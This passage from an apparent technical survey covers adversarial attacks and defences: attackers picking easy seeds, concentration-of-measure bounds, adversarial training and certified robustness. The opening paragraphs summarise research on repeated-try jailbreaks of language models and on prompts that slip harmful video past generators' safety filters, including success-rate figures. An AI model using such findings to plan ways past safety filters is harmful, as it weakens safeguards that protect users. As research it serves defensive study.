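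Repetition can also make an attack method look better than it is. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) examined a search for prompts that get harmful clips past the safety filters of video generators, which make a different clip each time they run the same prompt. When the researchers scored the search on the same clips it had used to select its prompts, it seemed to succeed for 46.7% of targets. On new clips, the rate was 7.5%, compared with 5.3% for asking directly. With a 7.5% chance per try, the formula gives a 37% chance of at least one success after 6 tries and 64% after 13, so luck alone could account for the higher figure. An attacker who needs only one clip can keep the lucky one, but the prompt that produced it is hardly better than a direct request.

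Inputs also differ in how hard they are to attack, which puts an attacker with a fixed starting input at a disadvantage. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of tries for half of all inputs and never succeeds for the other half, for an average of 10%. An attacker who takes a new random input each time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of success within ten tries. An attacker who must keep trying the same input has an 89% chance if it is from the easy half and no chance otherwise, so about 45% overall. More tries can never raise that above 50%. More generally, if θ is the chance that a try on a given input succeeds, the average of (1 − θ)^k over all inputs is never less than (1 − average θ)^k. Switching to a new random input after each failed try is therefore at least as good, on average, as trying the old one again.

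Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled these differences for harmful requests to language models. They assumed that each request has its own success chance θ, which follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After N tries at each request, the share that has never succeeded is then approximately

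Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This share shrinks much more slowly than (1 − e)^N. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations, the average chance per try is about 9%. After 100 tries at each request, the formula leaves about 27% of requests unbroken. If every try used a fresh random request, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be less than 1 in 10,000. From 100 real tries per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

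An attacker may not be able to make up for a fixed input by learning from each failure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking language model had several turns to break another model and could see how its earlier attempts had gone. Across 100 attack prompts, at every number of turns above one, it succeeded less often than the 1 − (1 − p)^T expected from T independent first attempts, where p is the single-turn success rate. This remained true after better attack prompts raised p from 20% to 26%. The expected rate comes from a formula rather than a second experiment, so it would be too high if some cases were harder than others.

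### Attacking the easiest seeds first

An attacker who can tell which seeds are easy does better than one who picks them at random. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured the difference in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. They gave a simulated black-box attacker 1,000 seed images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The target was a model trained to resist perturbations. The attacker could see the model's confidence in each label and change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range, and any wrong label counted as a success. The attack, AutoZOOM, uses repeated queries to estimate which changes will reduce the model's confidence in the correct label, and it stopped after 4,000 queries on a seed. It succeeded on 64.3% of the seeds and used an average of 2,632 queries per success, including queries on failed seeds.

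The researchers then compared three orders of attack. In the first, the attacker took the seeds in random order and finished with each before starting the next. In the second, the attacker queried every seed once and ranked the seeds by the model's loss, defined here as the gap between the logarithms of its confidence in the correct label and in the closest wrong one. A small gap means that the model is already close to changing its answer. In the third, the attacker knew in advance how many queries each seed would need. No real attacker has that knowledge, but this order shows the most that ranking could achieve. The researchers repeated the comparison with 100 images from ImageNet and an undefended model.

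| Target and pool | Successes wanted | Random order | Ranked by loss | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust model, 1,000 seeds | 10 | 25,005 queries | 1,070 | 34 |
| | 100 | 261,883 | 3,502 | 2,002 |
| ImageNet, undefended model, 100 seeds | 1 | 22,178 | 32,490 | 7,492 |
| | 5 | 199,595 | 89,541 | 49,255 |
| | 10 | 421,365 | 257,594 | 114,832 |

Ranking the seeds reduced the number of queries needed for the first ten successes on CIFAR-10 by 96%. Ranking takes one query per seed, so it used about 1,000 of the 1,070 queries, and the attacks used about 70. An attacker who knew in advance which ten seeds were easiest would have needed three or four queries for each. Even a model trained to resist perturbations therefore had a few inputs that were very easy to attack, which can't be seen from the average of 2,632 queries.

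On ImageNet, the first success took more queries with the same ranking than in random order. Suya and colleagues concluded that ranking offered little improvement there, although their own figures show that it cut the queries needed for five successes by more than half. The comparison for the first success may also understate the benefit of ranking. The 22,178 queries reported for random order are almost exactly half of the 44,354 that the researchers report elsewhere as this attack's average per success, and their other random-order figures fit the same pattern of counting half a success too few. If a first success in random order takes about 44,000 queries, ranking cut that number by roughly a quarter. The missing half success makes little difference for CIFAR-10, where the attacker wanted at least ten successes.

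Suya and colleagues suspected that ImageNet models fit natural images so closely that their confidence on those images doesn't predict how hard an attack will be. The type of model may matter as well. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) points out that in an undefended model, practically every input is close to an error, so there may be little meaningful difference between inputs. In models trained to resist perturbations, only some inputs are vulnerable, and the gap between the model's two highest outputs is a good guide to which ones. The rank correlation between this gap and the estimated distance to an error reached 0.86, although it was much weaker in two of the models tested. The attacker's aim may also matter. On ImageNet, the attacker had to make the model choose the label it considered least likely, and starting close to some other wrong label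 doesn't help much with that.

Ranking worked much better on ImageNet when the attacker prepared candidates offline. The attacker built adversarial examples against local models, ranked the seeds by how many of those models each example fooled and how few steps it took, then tried the examples on the target in that order. The first success took 28 queries on average, compared with about 15,000 in random order. On CIFAR-10, ten successes took about 20 queries instead of 24,054. The attacker could do most of the selection in private without a copy of the target, as long as the local models tended to fail on the same images.

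### Fragile images and stubborn ones

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, studied the differences between seeds on a larger scale. They used the 19,025 images in the ImageNet validation set that all seven of their models classified correctly. This excluded images that are hard to classify even without an attack, which an attacker free to choose would probably try first. They then tested whether adversarial examples built against one model also fooled another. This property, called transfer, lets an attacker target a black-box model without a long series of queries.

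Experimenters often use about 1,000 random images to test how well an attack transfers between models, so Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size. With the same attack and the same pair of models, the transfer success rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples. That difference came from chance alone, and an attacker who deliberately picks starting images can gain much more.

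To find easy seeds without attacking them, the researchers divided the model's second-highest probability for each unaltered image by its highest. A ratio near 1 means that the model gave its top two classes almost equal probability. The table gives average transfer rates for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios, the tenth with the highest, and the whole set. PGD is a standard attack that takes many small steps towards an error, and MI-FGSM is a variant that accumulates momentum across steps.

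| Model under attack | Attack | Hardest tenth | All images | Most fragile tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | PGD | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet | MI-FGSM | 80.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 53.2% | 68.2% | 81.7% |
| ViT-L | PGD | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |
| ViT-L | MI-FGSM | 50.3% | 63.6% | 75.7% |

Against AlexNet, an attacker who used PGD on the most fragile images succeeded about 50 times as often as one who had to use the hardest images. With MI-FGSM, which transferred far better, this advantage almost disappeared. In these results, choosing the seed helped most when the attack method was weak. The fragile images also needed smaller perturbations. For about half of the 19,025 images, ordinary noise or a change of contrast was enough to change at least one model's prediction.

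Ozbulak and colleagues suggested removing the images at both extremes to make experiments more reliable, which narrowed the 12.5-point range to 7.6. This helps when comparing two attacks on equal terms, but it also removes the fragile images that an attacker would look for. The researchers expected that such images could be used to get around defences.

### Newer evidence from pedestrian detectors and poisoned training data

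The models in those experiments are now old, but recent work has found the same kind of variation in other systems. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, studied white-box attacks that make a pedestrian detector overlook people. They wanted to predict from the unaltered image how many steps an attack would take. For each person in the picture, they calculated how far the detector's confidence was above its threshold (g), how fast it fell as the pixels changed in the most damaging direction (b), and how the fall curved (κ). Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives an estimate of the distance to the point where the person vanishes:

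r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg)).

If g = 1, b = 0.5 and κ = 0, the fall is a straight line and the distance is 2. With κ = 0.1, the fall levels off and the distance grows to about 2.8.

On two collections of street scenes, this estimate ranked images in nearly the same order as the number of steps PGD needed, with rank correlations of 0.975 and 0.922, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a different attack, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. The easiest images took only a few steps to attack, and the hardest took more than a hundred. Mostly the same images were hard for both attacks. Of the hardest fifth for one attack, 71% were also in the hardest fifth for the other on the first collection, and 80% on the second, compared with 20% if the rankings were unrelated. For both attacks, therefore, much of the difficulty comes from the image and the detector.

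Xu and colleagues used their estimate to spend more steps on hard images, because their attacker had to deal with a whole set of images. An attacker who needed only one success would start with the easiest image instead. Within each image, Xu and colleagues' attacker could target anyone, because an attack counted as successful once the detector missed any one person. They therefore scored each image by its most vulnerable pedestrian. An attacker who needed the detector to miss a particular person would have to use that person's score, even if it was higher.

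The success of attacks through training data also depends on the input. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) tests attacks that tamper with a small part of the training data so that the finished model gets one given test image wrong. The researchers ran 900 such attacks on CIFAR-10, pairing 100 pictures of planes with each of the nine wrong labels, and repeated each attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked every time for 58.67% of the pairs, but less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them. An attacker free to choose the picture and label could therefore pick a pair that almost always works, while one who must use a given pair has about a one in six chance of getting a difficult one.

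### What a fixed starting input takes away

An attacker with a fixed starting input can't choose seeds that are easy to attack. With one random image from the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker would have succeeded 64.3% of the time within 4,000 queries, and could do nothing to bring the odds closer to those of the ten easiest seeds. When AutoZOOM failed on a seed, Suya and colleagues' attacker lost the queries already used but could try another image, whereas an attacker with a fixed starting input has to continue with the same one or give up.

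How much an attacker gains by choosing the starting input depends on how far they may change it. Gilmer and colleagues drew a single line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits, with no attempt to hide it. The model had been trained to resist small perturbations, but it misread a digit after a median of only six queries. The attacker had a fixed starting input each time and needed no knowledge of the model. An attacker who can alter an image that much has little reason to look for a better one. If only faint changes are allowed, there may be no permitted change that makes the model misread a given image, and retrying with that image won't help.

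Often the attacker also gets just one attempt. If a site blocks an illegal stream of a boxing match, the pirate can't wait for a better match, and the fight may be over before a second version is ready. Someone who wants to post a compromising picture of a particular person may lose the account on the first upload. In such cases the repeated-tries formula applies with k = 1, so a robust accuracy of 70% leaves the attacker with a 30% chance of success, compared with 97% for ten seeds. A white-box attacker can still test beforehand, on a copy of the model, whether the attack will work. If it won't, they can avoid getting caught by not trying it, but they still have no other input to use.

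## When rare errors imply errors close to a given input

A fixed starting input can stop an attacker only if some inputs have no error close enough for the attacker to reach. If a classifier that makes any errors must have one close to almost every input, an attacker who is given an input is hardly worse off than one who chooses it. Several theorems prove that errors must be this close for certain kinds of data, and later experiments tested whether photographs are among them.

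### Concentration of measure

The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, if a region holds a sizable share of the data, nearly all the rest lies close to it.

Spheres show how this happens. On a globe of radius 1, the band within 0.1 of the equator's plane covers 10% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, it covers about 97%, because the squares of a point's 500 coordinates must sum to 1, so each coordinate is usually small. If a classifier is wrong on a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface, the cap on the globe starts at a height of 0.98, far from most points. In 500 dimensions it starts at a height of about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only a short distance from an error.

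### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), which later papers cite as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

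A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones, which puts its test error below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence. An attack then took random points as fixed starting inputs and moved each one in small steps towards an error, staying on the same sphere so that the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error found was only 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors, although some may still have existed.

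In their later paper on threat models, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that an attacker could reliably find errors at a test error below 10⁻⁸. Twenty million samples are too few to establish a rate that low, but a second, simpler network allowed a direct estimate. It labels a point by checking whether a₁z₁² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² is greater than 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside that range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million samples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues estimated its test error at about 10⁻²⁰ (elsewhere they give 10⁻¹¹ for a network with 394 wrong coefficients). A random point spreads its length over all the axes, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can move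 the point towards the axes with wrong coefficients until these effects no longer cancel.

### How test error limits the distance

For this dataset, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every possible classifier. Let e be the test error on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − e) / √n,

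where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with the given probability. The proof uses an older geometric result: of all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a cap is the one that keeps the other points farthest away on average. If the errors are spread out in any other way, they are closer still.

With 500 dimensions and a test error of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and √500 ≈ 22.4, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

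| Test error | Average distance to an error, at most about | Random points needed to find an error, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.17 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 10 million |

Reducing the test error from 1% to 1 in 10 million means that an attacker guessing at random needs 100,000 times as many guesses on average to find an error, but the average distance to the nearest error can grow by only slightly more than a factor of two. On this dataset, better accuracy therefore does far more to stop an attacker who submits random inputs than one who can perturb a given input.

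The researchers also measured 60 networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Wherever they could estimate the test error, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the bound, so the networks' errors were about as far away as errors that frequent can be.

The bound does not apply to a classifier without errors. When the researchers trained the simpler network on 50 million points, all its coefficients were in the right range and it had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a near-perfect classifier for the two spheres, even under attack and with a modest amount of training data.

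### The general theorem

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the argument from spheres to any concentrated data. They measure concentration with a function α(b), the largest share of the data that can lie more than distance b from a region holding at least half the data. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

The theorem has two parts:

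- If the test error e is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs are within distance b₁ of an error.
- If, in addition, α(b₂) is at most γ, at least a share 1 − γ of all inputs are within distance b₁ + b₂ of an error.

To prove the first part, call an input safe if it has no error within b₁, and suppose that at least half of all inputs are safe. Enlarging the safe region by b₁ then covers at least 1 − α(b₁) of the data. This is more than 1 − e, so the enlarged region must include some of the errors. But then some safe input has an error within b₁, which contradicts the definition of safe. For the second part, we know from the first that the inputs within b₁ of an error make up more than half of the data, so enlarging their region by b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂).

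Strings of independent bits are a simple example. If distance is the number of flipped bits, a classical result that the paper quotes implies that the share of n-bit strings within b flips of an error is at least

1 − exp(−b²/n) / e.

With 10,000 bits and a test error of 1%, flipping 304 bits (about 3%) is enough to reach an error from 99% of strings. With a million bits, about 3,035 flips (0.3%) are enough. The number of flips grows only with the square root of the length, so the attacker has to change a smaller fraction of a longer input.

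These results show that a nearby error exists, but they don't show that an attacker can find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find one in polynomial time when the data's features are independent, as in the bit strings, and the initial error is not negligible. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody left open whether images are concentrated.

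### Errors under random noise

We can apply the geometry to real networks by looking at noisy copies of a single image, because the distribution of those copies is known exactly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. They made two claims about such copies, only one of which is about the original image.

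**Distance from the original image.** Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and that the classifier gets a share e of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − e).

With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, the distance from the input to the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 away from the input, or 24 times as far. Nearly all of the noise's length runs parallel to the boundary, while an attacker can move straight toward it. In three dimensions, the parallel part would be much shorter, and a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away.

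Real boundaries aren't exactly flat, so the formula has to be tested. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance was close to the prediction. The prediction was least accurate for a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were farther away than predicted. In one case, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

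**Distance from the noisy copies.** The second claim needs no assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the classifier gets a fraction e < 1/2 of the noisy copies wrong, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − e). This expression again gives 0.23, but the distance is now measured from a typical noisy copy.

This guarantee does not apply to the original image. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything farther away. At σ = 0.1, it misclassifies about 1% of the noisy copies. Half the copies are within about 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires, but the original image is 5.7 from the nearest one. An attacker given a noisy copy could therefore cause an error with a much smaller change than an attacker given the original image.

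Such a classifier is artificial, but Ford and colleagues found one real exception to the flat-boundary picture. A network trained on adversarial examples from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better on noisy images.

Both claims use the error rate on noisy copies of one image, not ordinary test error. That rate can be high even when the classifier does well on clean images. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images correctly classified only 77.5% of noisy test images at σ = 0.15, while an ordinary network correctly classified 95% of clean ones.

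### Measuring concentration in real images

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had already found a sign that their bound doesn't carry over to images. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction. They drew a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation and treated the 1% of images beyond it as errors. The mean distance from an image to this region was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the nearest error of an ordinary network with a test error of 0.7%. The network's errors were therefore much closer than its error rate required.

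Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general test in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when enlarged by the permitted perturbation. If even the region that grows least expands to include nearly all images, every classifier with that test error is vulnerable. A classifier that erred only in a region that grows little would be safe around most other images. For L∞ perturbations, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region.

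*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary and found regions that grow much less. The table compares both results with networks that Madry and colleagues trained to resist perturbations. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images and permitted change | Error region | Share of images in it | Share within reach of it |
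|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| | Flat boundary | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boxes | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| | Flat boundary | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is uneven because the network had a higher test error than either constructed region. But when Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched for a region of similar size, they found one that grew only from 14.22% to 29.21%, far below the network's 52.96%. On MNIST, they had concluded that the trained network was close to the theoretical limit. The flat boundary overturns that conclusion, because the limit can be no higher than what the best known region achieves.

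These regions show only what is geometrically possible. Nobody trained a classifier whose errors are exactly these regions, and both papers note that learning one might be difficult or impossible. Real networks may also tend to err on particular kinds of images, so *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search to regions of images whose labels are sufficiently uncertain. Even so, the measurements rule out the explanation that networks have errors near most images merely because they have errors at all.

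### Why images might escape the theorems

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They use "concentrated" in almost the opposite sense, for data packed into a region whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. They proved that if a classifier withstands perturbations of a given size, at least one class must be packed this way. Packing alone isn't enough, since two classes could occupy the same small region. But if the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, because it can give each class's label to everything within the permitted distance of that class. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that the data is spread out.

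The most recent test gives mixed evidence. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, changing the number of dimensions but not the subject. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space, contrary to what most of the theorems assume. Attacks nevertheless became easier, both on ordinary networks and on ones designed to be robust. They could not tell whether the cause was the interaction between geometry and data or the design of the networks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, high-dimensional geometry is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

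### Robust around typical inputs, wrong elsewhere

The implication also fails in the other direction. A classifier can be safe around nearly every typical input and still be easy to fool for an attacker who chooses the input. A classifier that erred only in Prescott and colleagues' CIFAR-10 region would have a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, far better than the trained network in the table. But a test set attack would succeed after about 19 ordinary images on average, because the classifier would get 5.22% of them wrong.

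Errors can also lie outside the data. An L∞ ball of radius 0.3 around an MNIST image contains at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, of all possible images of that size. The balls around all 60,000 training images together cover less than 10⁻¹⁶⁸ of the space, so a classifier could be right throughout them and still be wrong on many other images. Most of those other images are meaningless static, but an attacker can use them if the threat model doesn't constrain the content of inputs.

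Some of those errors occur on digits that are still easy to read. Besides drawing lines across digits, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the same MNIST network by changing the background as much as they liked, while leaving the digit and a two-pixel margin around it alone. This reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, although other researchers had failed to break it with L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Even an attacker who must keep a particular digit can therefore benefit from errors outside the norm ball.

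### When the two attackers converge

An attacker given a fixed input has little disadvantage, beyond the effort of searching, compared with one who chooses the input when two conditions hold. The data must be so concentrated that a classifier's test error guarantees an error within the permitted distance of almost every input, and the attacker must have a practical way to find that error. On the two spheres, both conditions hold for a network with any measurable test error if the permitted perturbation is about 0.2 or more. For independent features, the theorems guarantee the same once the input is long enough.

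No such guarantee is known for photographs. Both attackers usually succeed against an undefended image classifier, but this is only a fact about the networks trained so far. Training can make their success rates differ again, as the CIFAR-10 network in the table shows. An attacker given a random image and allowed changes of up to 8/255 failed 47% of the time, whereas one who could choose the image would need to try about eight ordinary images to find one that the network misclassifies unchanged.

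## Defences that protect the surroundings of a given input

The CIFAR-10 network that withstood 47% of attacks on given images got its resistance from adversarial training. Its developers attacked it during training and taught it the correct labels for the altered images. Other defences go further by providing a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the label the network assigns to a given input.

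### Adversarial training

Madry and colleagues, who trained that network, wrote the method down in 2017 as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct label of the training image x, and δ is the perturbation. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding parameters that hold up against it. In practice, training alternates between the two:

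1. Take a training image x and its label y.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the altered image has left the norm ball around x, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered image, keeping the label y.

Suppose a toy model scores a two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5) as 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, where a positive score is correct. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the worst perturbation gives (0.4, 0.6), which scores 0.2. One training step on that altered image, using logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.18, −0.73). This raises the worst score under the allowed changes to x from 0.2 to about 0.43.

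Adversarial training uses the fixed starting input in three ways. The search for an altered image begins at a training example, it must stay within that example's norm ball, and the altered image keeps the example's label. The starting input is hard to give up because, without its label, a person would have to label every image the search produced.

Adversarial training therefore makes errors harder to find near the training examples and, if the robustness generalises, near new inputs from the same source. It gives no guarantee even there, because the search for perturbations during training can miss the worst one. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences, of various kinds, that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported.

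### Background pixels and random lines

Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3, was the strongest defence for that dataset in 2018. Gilmer and colleagues cut its accuracy to 0% by altering the backgrounds of images, and also defeated it by adding random lines, which took a median of six queries. Both attacks started from a given digit, so neither depended on the attacker choosing the input. They succeeded because their changes could exceed the 0.3 limit as long as the digit stayed readable.

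Training with a larger ball would not fix this. A uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within an L∞ distance of 0.5 of every possible image, so a classifier that was robust at that radius around both a 3 and an 8 would have to give the grey image both labels. The background attack can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of 1, and an L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. Gilmer and colleagues note that the same problem arises in the other norms, where a ball big enough to include their altered digits also includes images of different digits. Adversarial training on such a ball would teach the network to label some 8s as 3s.

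Developers could instead train on images with lines across them, but an attacker could then make another visible change, such as inverting the colours.

### A certificate from noisy copies

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to everything within some distance of a particular input. Randomized smoothing produces certificates by turning any classifier f into a new one, g. To label an input x, g makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives that label to a share p > 1/2 of all possible noisy copies, g returns it for every input within an L2 distance of

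R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius could change a single value completely, or all 3,072 values by about 0.02 each.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate how far an image is from a flat boundary. For g, the expression gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Moving x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, f's other labels all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If 1% of the copies are beyond that boundary, it is 2.33σ from x, and x must move that far before the boundary cuts the cloud in half and the vote is tied.

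Nobody can test all possible noisy copies, so we have to estimate p from a sample. If f gives all 1,000 sampled copies the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993, which certifies a radius of 1.23. If it gives 10,000 copies the same label, the radius grows only to 1.60. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that thousands of runs per image take too much computation, and that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. They were promoting a rival method, but the computation does limit testing, and most published evaluations cover at most 1,000 images.

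A smoothing certificate doesn't depend on the training data, and an operator can compute one for any input that arrives. If the input is an altered version of some original within distance R, g would have given the original the same label, so the attacker's change can't have affected the label. The certificate still holds if g's label for the original was wrong.

### A certificate from a limit on steepness

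The alternative method limits how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. If a classifier gives one label when f(x) is positive and another when it is negative, no perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/K can change the label at x. For example, if f(x) = 1.5 and K = 3, the certified radius is 0.5. This guarantee requires no sampling and has no chance of failure.

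Finding a value of K small enough to be useful is hard. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid K, but any overestimates in those constants multiply too. If a network has 32 layers, each with a constant of 1.5, the product is about 430,000. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using only layers with a constant of 1, such as rotations, shifts of the image and absolute values. They trained networks of up to two billion parameters this way on ImageNet.

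Protecting the surroundings of given images still lowered accuracy. The version trained for L2 perturbations of size 1 was provably robust and correct on 22.4% of test images, but it classified only 41.0% correctly without any attack, compared with 57.0% for a version trained for perturbations of about 0.14. A test set attack would succeed after an average of 1.7 random images against the first version and 2.3 against the second.

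### Local and global robustness

The certificates so far establish local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ with radius δ if it gives every input within δ of x₀ the same label as x₀. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that such a check covers one point in an infinite space and doesn't necessarily carry over to unchecked points.

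Global robustness applies to all inputs rather than only those near a given one. In its simplest form, it requires any two inputs within δ of each other to receive the same label. No useful classifier can meet this condition, because the label has to change somewhere on a straight line between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, and two points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together. Any workable definition must therefore make an exception near the boundaries between labels. Katz and colleagues let the label change but limited how much the network's confidence in any label could differ between neighbouring inputs.

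Even with an exception, the global form is much harder to verify. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For any given combination of ReLUs that are on and off, the whole network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ such combinations. In a local check, the input stays close to x₀, so most ReLUs stay on or stay off, and the verifier can ignore most combinations. A global check lets the input range over a large region, where far fewer ReLUs stay fixed. It also has to compare two inputs, which takes two copies of the network and doubles the number of ReLUs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

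### A "no answer" class near the boundaries

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made global robustness attainable by building it into the network. They add a "no answer" output and require only that no two nearby inputs receive different real labels, so a strip of "no answer" separates the classes.

The network calculates the score of "no answer" from its other scores. Let j be the leading class and yᵢ the score of class i, and let Kᵢ be a limit on how steeply that score can change. The score for "no answer" is the largest value, over all classes i other than j, of

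yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

This assumes the worst case, in which the leading score falls and a competitor's rises, both as fast as they can. Suppose the scores are 5.0 for "cat" and 3.6 for "dog", and K is 2 for both. With ε = 0.3, "no answer" scores 3.6 + (2 + 2) × 0.3 = 4.8, so the network returns "cat". With ε = 0.5, "no answer" scores 5.6, so the network returns "no answer".

Any real label the network gives is therefore locally robust with radius ε. Running this test with ε/2 is enough to guarantee that inputs within ε of each other never receive different real labels. If two such inputs did receive different real labels, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both, and the underlying classifier would have to give it both labels.

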